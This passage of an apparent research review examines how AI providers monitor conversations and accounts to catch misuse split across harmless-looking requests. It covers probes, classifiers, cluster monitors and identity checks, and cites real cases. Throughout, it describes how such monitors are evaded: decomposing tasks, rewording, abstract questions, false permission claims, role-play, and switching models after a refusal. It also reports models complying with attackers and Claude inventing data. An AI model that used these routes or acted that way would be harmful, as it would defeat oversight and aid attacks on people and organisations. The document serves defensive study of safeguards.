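Here *z_t* is the probe's current harm score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all positions *s*. In an exchange with only two positions, scored −2 for the opening and 3 for the later passage, the opening would get less than 1% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless and still learn to detect harm in what follows. This is right for pupils doing their homework, but it also lets the general answer through.

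The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier and combines its score with the probe's. The probe and the classifier agreed less closely than two ordinary classifiers did, which makes them more useful together. The table compares the four systems, with the older system's cost set at 100.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per million | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
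|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages of exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older system, they would have this few failures less than 5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than any of the separate comparisons, although the questions and rewards changed partway through the programme.

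Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as an attack that gets the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. About 55,000 in a million exchanges would get a second check.

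Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. But a more recent version of that older design refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that version is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. The clearest gain is in efficiency. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the first generation added 23.7%.

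### How well have these systems held up?

Human testing may no longer reliably show how hard these classifiers are to beat. Even in the original study, experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without probes.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, describes an automated attacker that the company compared with paid human testers on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human programme ran for weeks to months. This makes the 1,736 hours of human effort less reassuring than they seemed in January, but Anthropic has not yet published how complete the extracted answers were, so we can't tell from this result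 how often the classifiers failed outright.

Companies still deploy this kind of safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists real-time classifiers among the model's protections against chemical and biological misuse, along with access controls and payments for reporting jailbreaks. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the model's cybersecurity safeguards use a probe on all traffic and a language-model classifier on flagged conversations.

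Google has deployed probes in Gemini too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They studied probes that read only the model's input, which could include earlier turns of the conversation. The probe they selected missed 9% of short cyberattack requests but 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. It also flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed fewer of the multi-turn attacks (14%) but flagged more of the harmless conversations (20%).

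Those multi-turn attacks escalated gradually from harmless or ambiguous requests to openly malicious ones, so the probe had an explicit request to detect. A conversation that stays abstract would give it much less to detect.

### Following a conversation as it develops

A sequential monitor rereads the conversation after each new message and assesses the requests as a whole. Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight version in 2025 and built a set of decomposition attacks, DecomposedHarm, to test it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* later tested similar monitors on the same attacks, and the results here come from that test.

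The test used 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless counterparts. Each harmful task was split into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. A small model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools. Monitors then scored the conversations, and the researchers compared how many harmful ones each monitor caught while flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones.

A monitor that judged each of the agent's messages alone caught 78% of the harmful conversations. When it could also read the earlier messages, it caught 94%. A sequential monitor that judged the combined purpose of the tasks caught 96%. These monitors all used Gemma 4, so the comparison is good evidence that reading the full conversation helps against decomposition attacks. However, Gemma 4 also wrote the agent's side, and the attackers weren't trying to evade these particular monitors.

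Chen and colleagues found that adding unrelated harmless tasks made the attacks harder to recognise. The later benchmark includes such conversations, with a 50% chance of a harmless request in each gap between harmful ones, so an attack with seven requests would get three harmless ones on average. A patient attacker could add far more, as in the tests by Brown and colleagues, where only one request in thousands was harmful.

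Giving a safeguard more history does not guarantee better judgement. The benchmark paper cites another group's finding that an agent could hide a side task across several code changes from monitors that were just given more history. In that work, only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught the side task.

In one test session in *NEXUS* (2026), an agent read a sensitive file, summarised it, and later sent the contents to an outside address. The last step looked like an ordinary network request, but a monitor with a record of the earlier steps could recognise the leak. Across 120 sessions, the monitor caught every critical step with such a record and none without it. The test was built so that no single step contained the whole pattern, so the result shows why a record is needed but not how often it would help catch new attacks.

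*SpecGuard* (2026) compares a wider range of defences on harmful multi-turn conversations. Two ordinary classifiers had AUCs of 0.69 and 0.73 on one dataset, and a stateful detector had 0.91. But three defences that changed the protected model scored between 0.83 and 0.87, so memory probably explains only part of the detector's advantage over the classifiers.

### Long conversations are harder to monitor

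If a monitor rereads the conversation after every message, the total amount of text it processes grows quickly. If all *n* messages are the same length, it reads one message, then two, then three, for a total of *n(n + 1)/2*. For 20 messages, that is 210 messages' worth of text instead of 20. Operators can avoid repeating most of the computation by saving intermediate results, which is how Anthropic's exchange classifier can keep checking a reply as it grows.

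A probe can avoid rereading the conversation by carrying a small summary forward. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one with about 350,000 trainable parameters that updates its summary at each token. They set both the probe and a text monitor, Kimi K3, to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set. In new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

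This difference doesn't measure the value of memory, because the probe was trained on over a million labelled passages about cybersecurity, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model working from instructions. Even a probe without its own memory has some information about the conversation's history, since a model's activations at each word depend on the earlier text. Kimi K3 and the other text classifiers were also better at judging isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed.

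Both kinds of monitor became less accurate as the preceding conversation grew. One reason may be that a short harmful passage is easy to miss in a lot of harmless text. Kramár and colleagues tested this with prompts of up to about a million tokens. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks. Another probe, which used the highest scores from anywhere in the prompt, missed none but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The probe they selected averaged scores over stretches of ten tokens and used the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts.

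That solution works when the harm is concentrated in one place. If a general description appears early and the details appear much later, neither passage may score high on its own. A monitor would have to connect them, and none of these long-prompt tests measured whether monitors can do this.

### A warning can come too early or too late

A monitor also has to raise the alarm at a useful time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* marks a window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first harmful commitment until it carries out the overall goal. The sequential monitor that caught 96% of harmful conversations raised its first alarm within this window only 17% of the time. The best monitor did so in about half the conversations.

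Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. Early alarms interrupt work before the agent has done anything wrong. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the harmful step arose.

With abstraction-then-specification, the monitor is more likely to flag the conversation too late. Nothing looks suspicious until the pupil names the exams, and by then the chatbot has already coloured the dots. Blocking the next reply stops the chatbot from turning the colours into a timetable, but the pupil can do that by hand.

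Late detection is more useful when the conversion is difficult. If a task has hundreds of details that must fit together, the person may still need the model's help after the specification step, and the monitor can block that help. The value of a full-conversation safeguard therefore depends partly on how much work remains when the subject first appears.

### What never enters the conversation

Even a monitor that reads everything has nothing to go on when pupils add the exam names by hand, and a simple calculation shows how much this limits it. Let *s* be the share of rule-breaking pupils who reveal the exams to the chatbot, and *f* the share of honest pupils the school is willing to flag by mistake. Suppose honest pupils never mention the exams, and the remaining conversations look the same whoever wrote them. The highest possible share of rule-breakers caught is

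*s + (1 − s)f*

If two in ten rule-breakers reveal the exams, a perfect monitor with no false alarms catches 20% of rule-breakers. If the school accepts false alarms for 5% of honest pupils, the monitor still catches only 24%. The extra four points come from randomly flagging conversations about dots. Better training can bring a real monitor closer to this limit but can't raise the limit.

Operators can block more requests near a dangerous subject. In a post on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" that deliberately blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This should help when an abstract question still resembles the restricted subject, but it would do little about one that doesn't, such as a textbook question on colouring dots.

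Finally, a monitor can read only the traffic it receives. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of harmful stories built up over several image requests, concludes that only a provider with access to the whole session can feasibly monitor it in progress. Even a provider's own monitoring can have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month period, ending in April 2026, when Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not cover those contractor chats. And if a pupil gets the colours from one company's chatbot and the timetable from another's, each company has only half of the conversation.

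## Can misuse be spotted across separate conversations and accounts?

A monitor that reads one whole conversation already has the relevant messages. When someone spreads questions over several conversations or accounts, the operator has to find the related messages before a filter can judge their combined content.

### Finding the requests that belong together

Suppose the pupil again splits the timetable into three questions, about the hall, the subjects that share pupils, and art and French, and asks each in a separate chat. A teacher who saw the three questions together would probably guess that somebody was drawing up an exam timetable, but someone would first have to find them among the 10,000 questions that other pupils sent the chatbot that week.

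The usual tool for this is an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator can then look up the earlier requests closest to a new one. This works well for rewordings of one question but less well for parts of one task, which may have little in common. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of a robotics project, where someone asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration.

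Abstraction makes the search even harder. The closest matches to a question about coloured dots are other questions about coloured dots, nearly all from pupils doing their maths homework. A search by similarity would group our pupil's question with those and fail to connect it to the same pupil's earlier question about the school hall.

The operator could accept looser matches, but more unrelated users would then match by chance. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, so even a test that wrongly linked one pair in a billion would produce 500 false links. Matching also fails if the pupil asked a single abstract question and did the rest by hand, because there is no second request to link it to.

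### A bound on the risk from scattered answers

How much this matters depends on how useful the scattered answers are. Liao and colleagues asked whether these answers become more useful as models improve, and began with a theorem.

Imagine that someone asks *k* permitted questions in separate conversations and then combines the answers. Let *R* be the probability that the result is something forbidden. Let *R₀* be the same probability if the answers had come from the model's training distribution, meaning the pattern of replies that a perfect learner would have picked up from the training data. The theorem states that

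*|R − R₀| ≤ √(kΔ/2)*

Here Δ is the model's excess loss, which measures how much worse the model predicts replies to permitted questions than that perfect learner would.

The proof has four steps. Excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For *k* separate answers, the divergences add up to *kΔ*. Combining the answers can't increase the total, because the person combines them in the same way wherever they came from. Finally, by Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs by at most *√(d/2)* between two distributions with a divergence of *d*.

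With five answers and an excess loss of 0.02, the gap is at most √0.05, or about 0.22. A better model with an excess loss of 0.002 would have a gap of at most about 0.07.

The bound limits how far a model's risk can be from *R₀* in either direction, so it doesn't prove that risk rises with scale. If *R₀* is 0.30, the weaker model's risk can be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.52, and the better model's from 0.23 to 0.37. Risk could therefore rise from 0.10 to 0.30 as the model improves, or fall from 0.50 to 0.30. If the training data contain nothing that could add up to the forbidden result, *R₀* is 0 and a smaller excess loss forces the risk towards 0. Liao and colleagues call their claim conditional.

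The bound is also loose for answers of realistic length, because Δ covers the whole reply. If a model's excess loss were 0.01 for each of 200 small pieces of text, Δ would be 2 and the bound for five answers would be about 2.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so that bound would rule nothing out. Training a model to refuse probably loosens the bound further, since it deliberately moves replies away from patterns in the original data. I would treat the theorem as describing a mechanism and rely on the experiments for evidence that the mechanism matters.

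### Do larger models give more useful pieces?

In the first experiment, Liao and colleagues used 100 how-to articles on harmless household tasks. They had a language model break each article into separate facts, then mixed those facts into ordinary web text without including the complete instructions. They trained small models of five widths on this text and measured how well each could predict the missing instructions. Wider models predicted them better.

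Wider models predict most text better, so the experiment needed a control. The paper describes this control in two ways. In the main text, it is a second set of 100 instructions whose facts also went into the training text. According to the appendix, both versions of the experiment tested the same instructions, and only the facts in the training text differed. The appendix's version would be a much better control because it isolates the effect of having the right facts, whereas the two sets of instructions in the main text's version might differ in difficulty. The gap between the test and the control grew with width either way, but this is stronger evidence if the appendix is right.

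The second experiment used 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 fields, and eight existing models. One unrestricted model split each goal into five neutral questions and later combined the answers. Only the model answering the questions changed. Four other language models then judged which of two combined results would help more with the goal, and a result won if at least three of them chose it. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to give more useful answers.

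Comparing models within a family is fairer than comparing models from different companies, but larger and smaller models in a family may still differ in training as well as size. The judges also often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four agreed on a winner for 485 of the 600 goals, but all four agreed for only 123. Liao and colleagues also scored each result separately on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98 and Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, averaged 0.85. The two are probably not that close in practical usefulness, because specific and convincing text can score well even when it is wrong.

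The experiment also did not measure misuse uplift, because it had no condition in which the unrestricted model answered its own five questions. Some of what the judges rewarded may have come from the unrestricted model.

Another model sorted all 24,000 answers to the smaller questions into full refusals, partial refusals that still gave some useful information, and ordinary answers. The table shows the results for the two models that refused most and the average for all eight.

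| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |
| All eight models | 3.2% | 7.2% | 89.7% |

GPT-5.2 withheld something more often than any other model, yet its answers led to some of the most useful results. A partial refusal can decline the suspicious part of a question and still explain the considerations that matter, which is often what the person combining the answers needs. DeepSeek-Chat was comparatively less useful to the attacker, plausibly because of its full refusals. If refusals occurred at random, a rate of 11.1% would leave at least one answer missing from about 44% of sets of five.

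This is a good reason not to count every reply that contains a refusal as a success for the safeguard. It doesn't establish that partial refusals caused GPT-5.2's high score, because the model answered 79% of the questions without any refusal and was probably the most knowledgeable of the eight.

### Searching by purpose

Liao and colleagues then tried to build a better search by further training MiniLM, a small embedding model. The training moved the embeddings of questions from the same task closer together and those of questions from different tasks further apart, regardless of wording. The resulting model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, has only 22 million parameters.

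The main test used each question in turn as the new request and searched for the others from the same task. The table shows the share of those questions that appeared among the ten closest matches, first with the original wording and then after another model had reworded the questions.

| Search model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM without the further training | 69.1% | 53.0% |
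| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 71.9% | 58.8% |
| IntentAlign-MiniLM | 76.6% | 64.9% |

The small model outperformed one more than 25 times its size, so training to recognize purpose mattered more than size here. Rewording still lowered its score by about 12 percentage points.

The researchers then gave a language model each new question along with its closest matches, to be judged together. With one match, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 49.5% of the questions that came from harmful tasks. With five, it flagged 76.5%, and 91.2% of its flags were correct. When the researchers skipped the search and supplied five questions known to belong to the same task, it flagged 77.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from the judgement rather than the search. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, caught only 58.5% of the questions from harmful tasks, but about 95% of its flags were correct.

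Real traffic contains far more unrelated material, so Liao and colleagues also hid the questions among 50,000 genuine chatbot requests. IntentAlign-MiniLM's first match came from the right task 95.7% of the time. Adding questions from 24 competing tasks reduced this to 91.0%. Adding five questions per original that were similar in meaning but came from other tasks reduced it to 77.2%. Accuracy fell most for harmful questions. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models ranked a question from the same task first for 51–62% of harmful questions and 88–96% of harmless ones.

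Lookalikes were therefore a bigger obstacle than volume, at least with 50,000 requests. This likely makes abstraction-then-specification harder to detect, because a good abstract question has lookalikes by design. The tests changed the wording of questions but kept their subject. A trained search can learn that questions about halls and shared pupils often belong to one task. It can learn much less from a question about dots, which could belong to thousands of tasks.

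### Monitoring many accounts at once

Other researchers have built complete monitors on the same principle. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator has no reliable information about who sent a request and must work from the text alone. The system uses two embedding models, one trained to place the parts of a harmful task close together and an ordinary one that recognises repeated questions. If the ordinary model closely matches a new request to an earlier one, the system repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the trained model places it close enough to any earlier request.

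On a test set drawn from 3.62 million requests, TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Because that error rate applies to each request, someone who sent 50 harmless requests could have up to a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent.

Copying earlier decisions protects pupils who all send in the same homework question. It would also protect the pupil who wants a timetable, if the system had allowed that question before. Counting a single blocked request as success is generous. In a related test, the first block came at about the third request on average, after the attacker had already received one or two answers.

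*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses computer security tasks spread over several accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, and the system then groups the request with similar ones from any account. When a cluster has gathered enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. About 99% of traffic never reaches this last step and so has almost no delay. The user-level record tested by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues started from a known user, whereas this system has to use the clusters to work out which accounts belong together.

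The clusters helped moderately when there were 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. When both monitors refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, the cluster monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%. To catch 85%, the cluster monitor had to refuse something in 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary monitor. The advantage was smaller than with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, and real traffic is likely to contain far more than 100 for every harmful one.

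Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. One weakness they found was that using different vocabulary for the same task could split related requests between clusters and delay the review. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several nearby clusters. That should help when the vocabulary changes a little, but it is less likely to help when a question moves to another subject, because its cluster may be far from the others.

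Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to get past it reused variations of the same attempt across accounts. That repetition is useful evidence, but someone who needs only one general answer doesn't produce it.

### Rare misusers and many false alarms

Suppose a service has a million users, and 100 of them are misusing it. A detector catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users is misusing the service. At ten minutes per case, human review would take nearly 1,700 hours.

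A detector that caught all 100 misusers would add only ten correct flags. Reducing the false alarms matters much more.

| Honest users wrongly flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

This is why the result of the test by Liao and colleagues, in which 91.2% of flags were correct, would not carry over to a real service. If harmful and harmless questions were equally common in that test, the judge must have wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a million honest users would trigger about 70,000 false flags.

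A second detector can help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones. But the mistakes would probably be related, because honest users who set off the first detector are likely to be chemists, security engineers and others whose work looks suspicious, and they will often set off the second too.

A false alarm does far more damage if it closes an account, which can make someone lose their work, than if it only triggers another automatic check. Grouping users together also allows a mistake that can't happen when each user's record is kept separate. The chatbot might refuse a pupil because strangers' questions happened to fit with the pupil's own.

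### Linking accounts

Operators have evidence besides the text of conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with the company's model Claude. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese AI companies that were using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. It linked the accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other technical data. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

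This shows that linking conversations and accounts can work on a very large scale, though the attribution is Anthropic's own. These users were also unusually conspicuous, averaging nearly 700 exchanges per account and repeatedly sending variations of similar requests. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and made this traffic harder to find by mixing it with unrelated customers' traffic. A person who asked five questions across two accounts would leave far fewer traces.

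A case that did not involve staged questions shows how hard it can be to link accounts, even when the operator is looking for returning users. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who went on to carry out a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. The shooting left eight people dead, DW reported. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but its head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that the company discovered the person's second account only after the person's name became public.

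*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an operator who can't tell which identities are sharing answers can't reliably stop decomposition attacks through monitoring alone without refusing many honest users.

People can also divide their questions between companies. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. This can help expose a network of fraudulent accounts, because investigators can compare the accounts' addresses and payment details. It would be little help in spotting a pupil who has one ordinary account with each of two companies, unless the companies also compared what their customers asked. Few customers would welcome that comparison, and it would still miss questions the pupil put to a model running at home.

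### What monitoring costs in privacy

All of these methods require somebody to keep and search people's conversations, which can include medical worries, legal problems and trade secrets. Technical data about an account can also reveal who is using it. Anthropic traced some of the fraudulent distillation accounts to individual researchers, and the same method could identify people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

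Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) is an attempt to learn from conversations without exposing individuals. It groups millions of conversations and shows analysts a summary of each group. It has uncovered coordinated misuse, including automated spam from multiple accounts. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, Clio tries to remove personal details, discards groups with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) and has a language model check each summary for anything private.

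Discarding small groups protects the privacy of a person with an unusual problem, but it also removes the evidence when someone asks five unusual questions to get restricted content. Any system that hides what only a few people did will have trouble finding misuse by a few people, so a tool like Clio is better suited to detecting large campaigns than staged questions.

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the operator deletes their prompts and the model's replies once it has processed them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while the safety systems that were compatible with zero retention assessed each interaction alone.

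Anthropic and OpenAI at first took opposite approaches. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required the model's prompts and replies to be kept for at least 30 days, with no zero-retention option. In August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that, according to Channel Insider, should detect abuse across related sessions without letting OpenAI's staff read the prompts or replies.

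By September, Anthropic had decided to drop its data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that businesses had found the rule hard to reconcile with sensitive information. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the monitoring records in their own cloud storage. According to Help Net Security, they can also hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. Anthropic began phasing it in during autumn 2026 and offered eligible customers zero retention for internal uses in the meantime.

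These designs could reduce the conflict between privacy and monitoring, especially if no person ever needs to read an innocent customer's messages. Some conflict would remain, because an automated system still has to process the conversations and a false alarm may lead to questions about confidential work. Records kept in each customer's own storage may also be harder to compare between customers, which would make it harder to spot someone using several accounts. A 30-day record can't connect questions asked three months apart.

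### Checking who is asking

An operator can avoid part of the search by checking who its users are. If every pupil has to log in with a school identity card, questions from a pupil's three separate chats all go into one record. Identity checks also make it easier to enforce a cap on the number of questions.

Identity checks could also let honest specialists get more help. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which ties stronger security capabilities to identity, has grown since its launch in February 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards", and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes extra tiers for people who provide more proof that they defend computer systems. Without such a scheme, a company has to set one rule for security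 engineers and anonymous strangers, so the engineers get less help because of the risk the strangers pose.

Individual members must pass an identity check that includes a government document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 2026, they have also needed a passkey tied to a physical device, and accounts without one return to ordinary access. The passkey makes it harder for a thief to use a trusted account, but it can't stop the owner from passing on the answers.

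Verifying a user's identity doesn't establish their intentions, however. A qualified engineer with a valid passport can still misuse a model, and two verified people can pool their answers. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for a similar programme for businesses and security specialists, that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Special access can also attract fraud. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened the checks on those routes.

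Identity checks also burden some people more than others. A large company can easily supply documents and references, but an independent researcher, a student or someone without the right papers may not be able to, even with a good reason to ask. Others may avoid asking about a sensitive subject if the question is permanently linked to their name. Whoever stores the identity documents also has to protect them, and a leak that connected names with questions would be worse than a leak of either alone.

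I think vetted access makes sense where the dangerous answers are easy to recognise and relatively few people need them. Detailed help with attacking computer systems may qualify. The company can then restrict those answers to vetted users without affecting most people, and accept that some determined people will still get them.

Vetted access does little about a general question such as the one about dots, because it falls outside any restricted category. Compulsory identity checks for all users would at least put that question and any later one about exams in the same record. But if the pupil never asked the later question, the school would have no reason to refuse the first, even though it knew who had sent it.

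## Has staged questioning been seen in real misuse?

Attackers split tasks to get them past the safeguards of commercial models. Researchers have found this in attackers' own records, and Anthropic and OpenAI have described it in reports on accounts they closed. None of these published cases is a confirmed example of abstraction-then-specification, although a few come close.

### What attackers' own logs contain

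The most direct evidence comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group. In August 2026 it published an analysis of prompt logs, the records that AI coding tools leave on users' computers. The logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

Talos found that splitting risky work across several sessions and files was an effective way past the safeguards. But many attackers did not need to split anything. Most of the time they told the model "I'm allowed to do this", and it complied. One of the most common approaches was to claim, without proof, to own the equipment. Talos did not publish the number of logs, or the share that involved splitting or a claim of permission, so readers cannot tell from its report how often either happens.

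Talos concluded that safeguards accomplished little even when they engaged, but some of its own cases suggest that they were inconsistent rather than useless. In 64 sessions left by one Portuguese-speaking operator, the model sometimes asked for written authorisation and sometimes accepted a short claim of ownership. With another user, who seemed to be a beginner, the model often demanded proof of permission before continuing.

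One inexperienced attacker said they were testing their own network's defences against floods of traffic. The model began to object as the real purpose became clear, but it had already supplied a basic working tool. In another case, a model refused and the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

The clearest example of splitting is the Hephaestus toolkit, which divided a hacking campaign among more than a dozen AI agents so that none of them had the whole objective. Its operators broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected. The splitting may not be the reason, because models also helped many attackers who had only falsely claimed to have permission, and nobody tested whether the models would have refused the Hephaestus campaign if given the whole objective.

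A provider may also have flagged or closed some of these accounts without leaving any trace in the files that Talos recovered from the attacker's computer.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to break into computer systems. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

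The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. They hid their overall plan by having their software give Claude the work as separate technical tasks. Anthropic said each task looked legitimate in isolation. But the company also called role-play the key to persuading Claude, so the false identity may have mattered more than splitting up the work.

Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of the "sustained nature of the attack". At its peak, the group was sending several requests per second. After detecting the campaign, the company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and closing accounts as it found them.

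Outsiders have had trouble checking this account. The article *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators, such as details of the attacking computers, that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. It also described the campaign as unsurprising and its success as limited. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data.

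These disputes are mostly about how important and how automated the campaign was, not whether the operators split their tasks. But the evidence that they did also depends on Anthropic's account, because its report doesn't reproduce the requests.

### Harmless-looking parts, assembled elsewhere

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who used several ChatGPT accounts to work on malicious software. The model refused direct requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that could also have legitimate uses, and then "likely assembled" them elsewhere. OpenAI couldn't verify what happened outside its own service.

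Evidence from outside ChatGPT helped OpenAI work out who was behind such accounts. It saw the Russian-speaking users posting about their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. Someone had registered another account with an email address that had reportedly also sent fraudulent messages. OpenAI places much of this activity in a "gray zone", where the same request could be innocent or abusive, and says it therefore looks at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges.

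OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these actors capabilities beyond what public sources offered. The models could still have helped with misuse, since a model can save someone weeks of work without providing new information.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a rare figure on refusals, from an Iranian operation that used free accounts to develop spying software aimed at people inside Iran. The operation broke its projects into web-development requests that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gave no refusal rate for the split requests, so the size of the drop is unknown. Some drop is expected, because a model should usually answer a request that looks harmless.

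In other cases, the work already consisted of ordinary tasks, so nobody needed to break up a forbidden request. A Russia-based buyer used Claude to find suppliers and draft documents for goods with military uses, and Anthropic described the individual requests as seemingly mundane. Another operation ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Its instructions looked like those of any role-play service, and the deception wasn't visible in a single exchange.

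In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers stopped a request for help with a biology grant application, which led to an investigation that uncovered a platform giving dozens of researchers access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found that people may use different models at different stages of an operation.

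### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 a US soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. According to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025), his questions covered explosive rifle targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. TechSpot reported that he asked a series of questions over the course of an hour.

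A reporter later put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT and received detailed answers to 21 of them in less than eight minutes, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). It refused the other, which was about ammunition. The soldier may have received different replies, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

He asked about particular products and local laws, one after another. Nothing in these reports suggests that he met a refusal and then broke his request into smaller parts, or that he disguised the subject. Someone splitting a task on purpose could have asked the same questions, but ordinary information seeking is the better explanation. His questions were concrete from the start, so this isn't a case of abstraction-then-specification.

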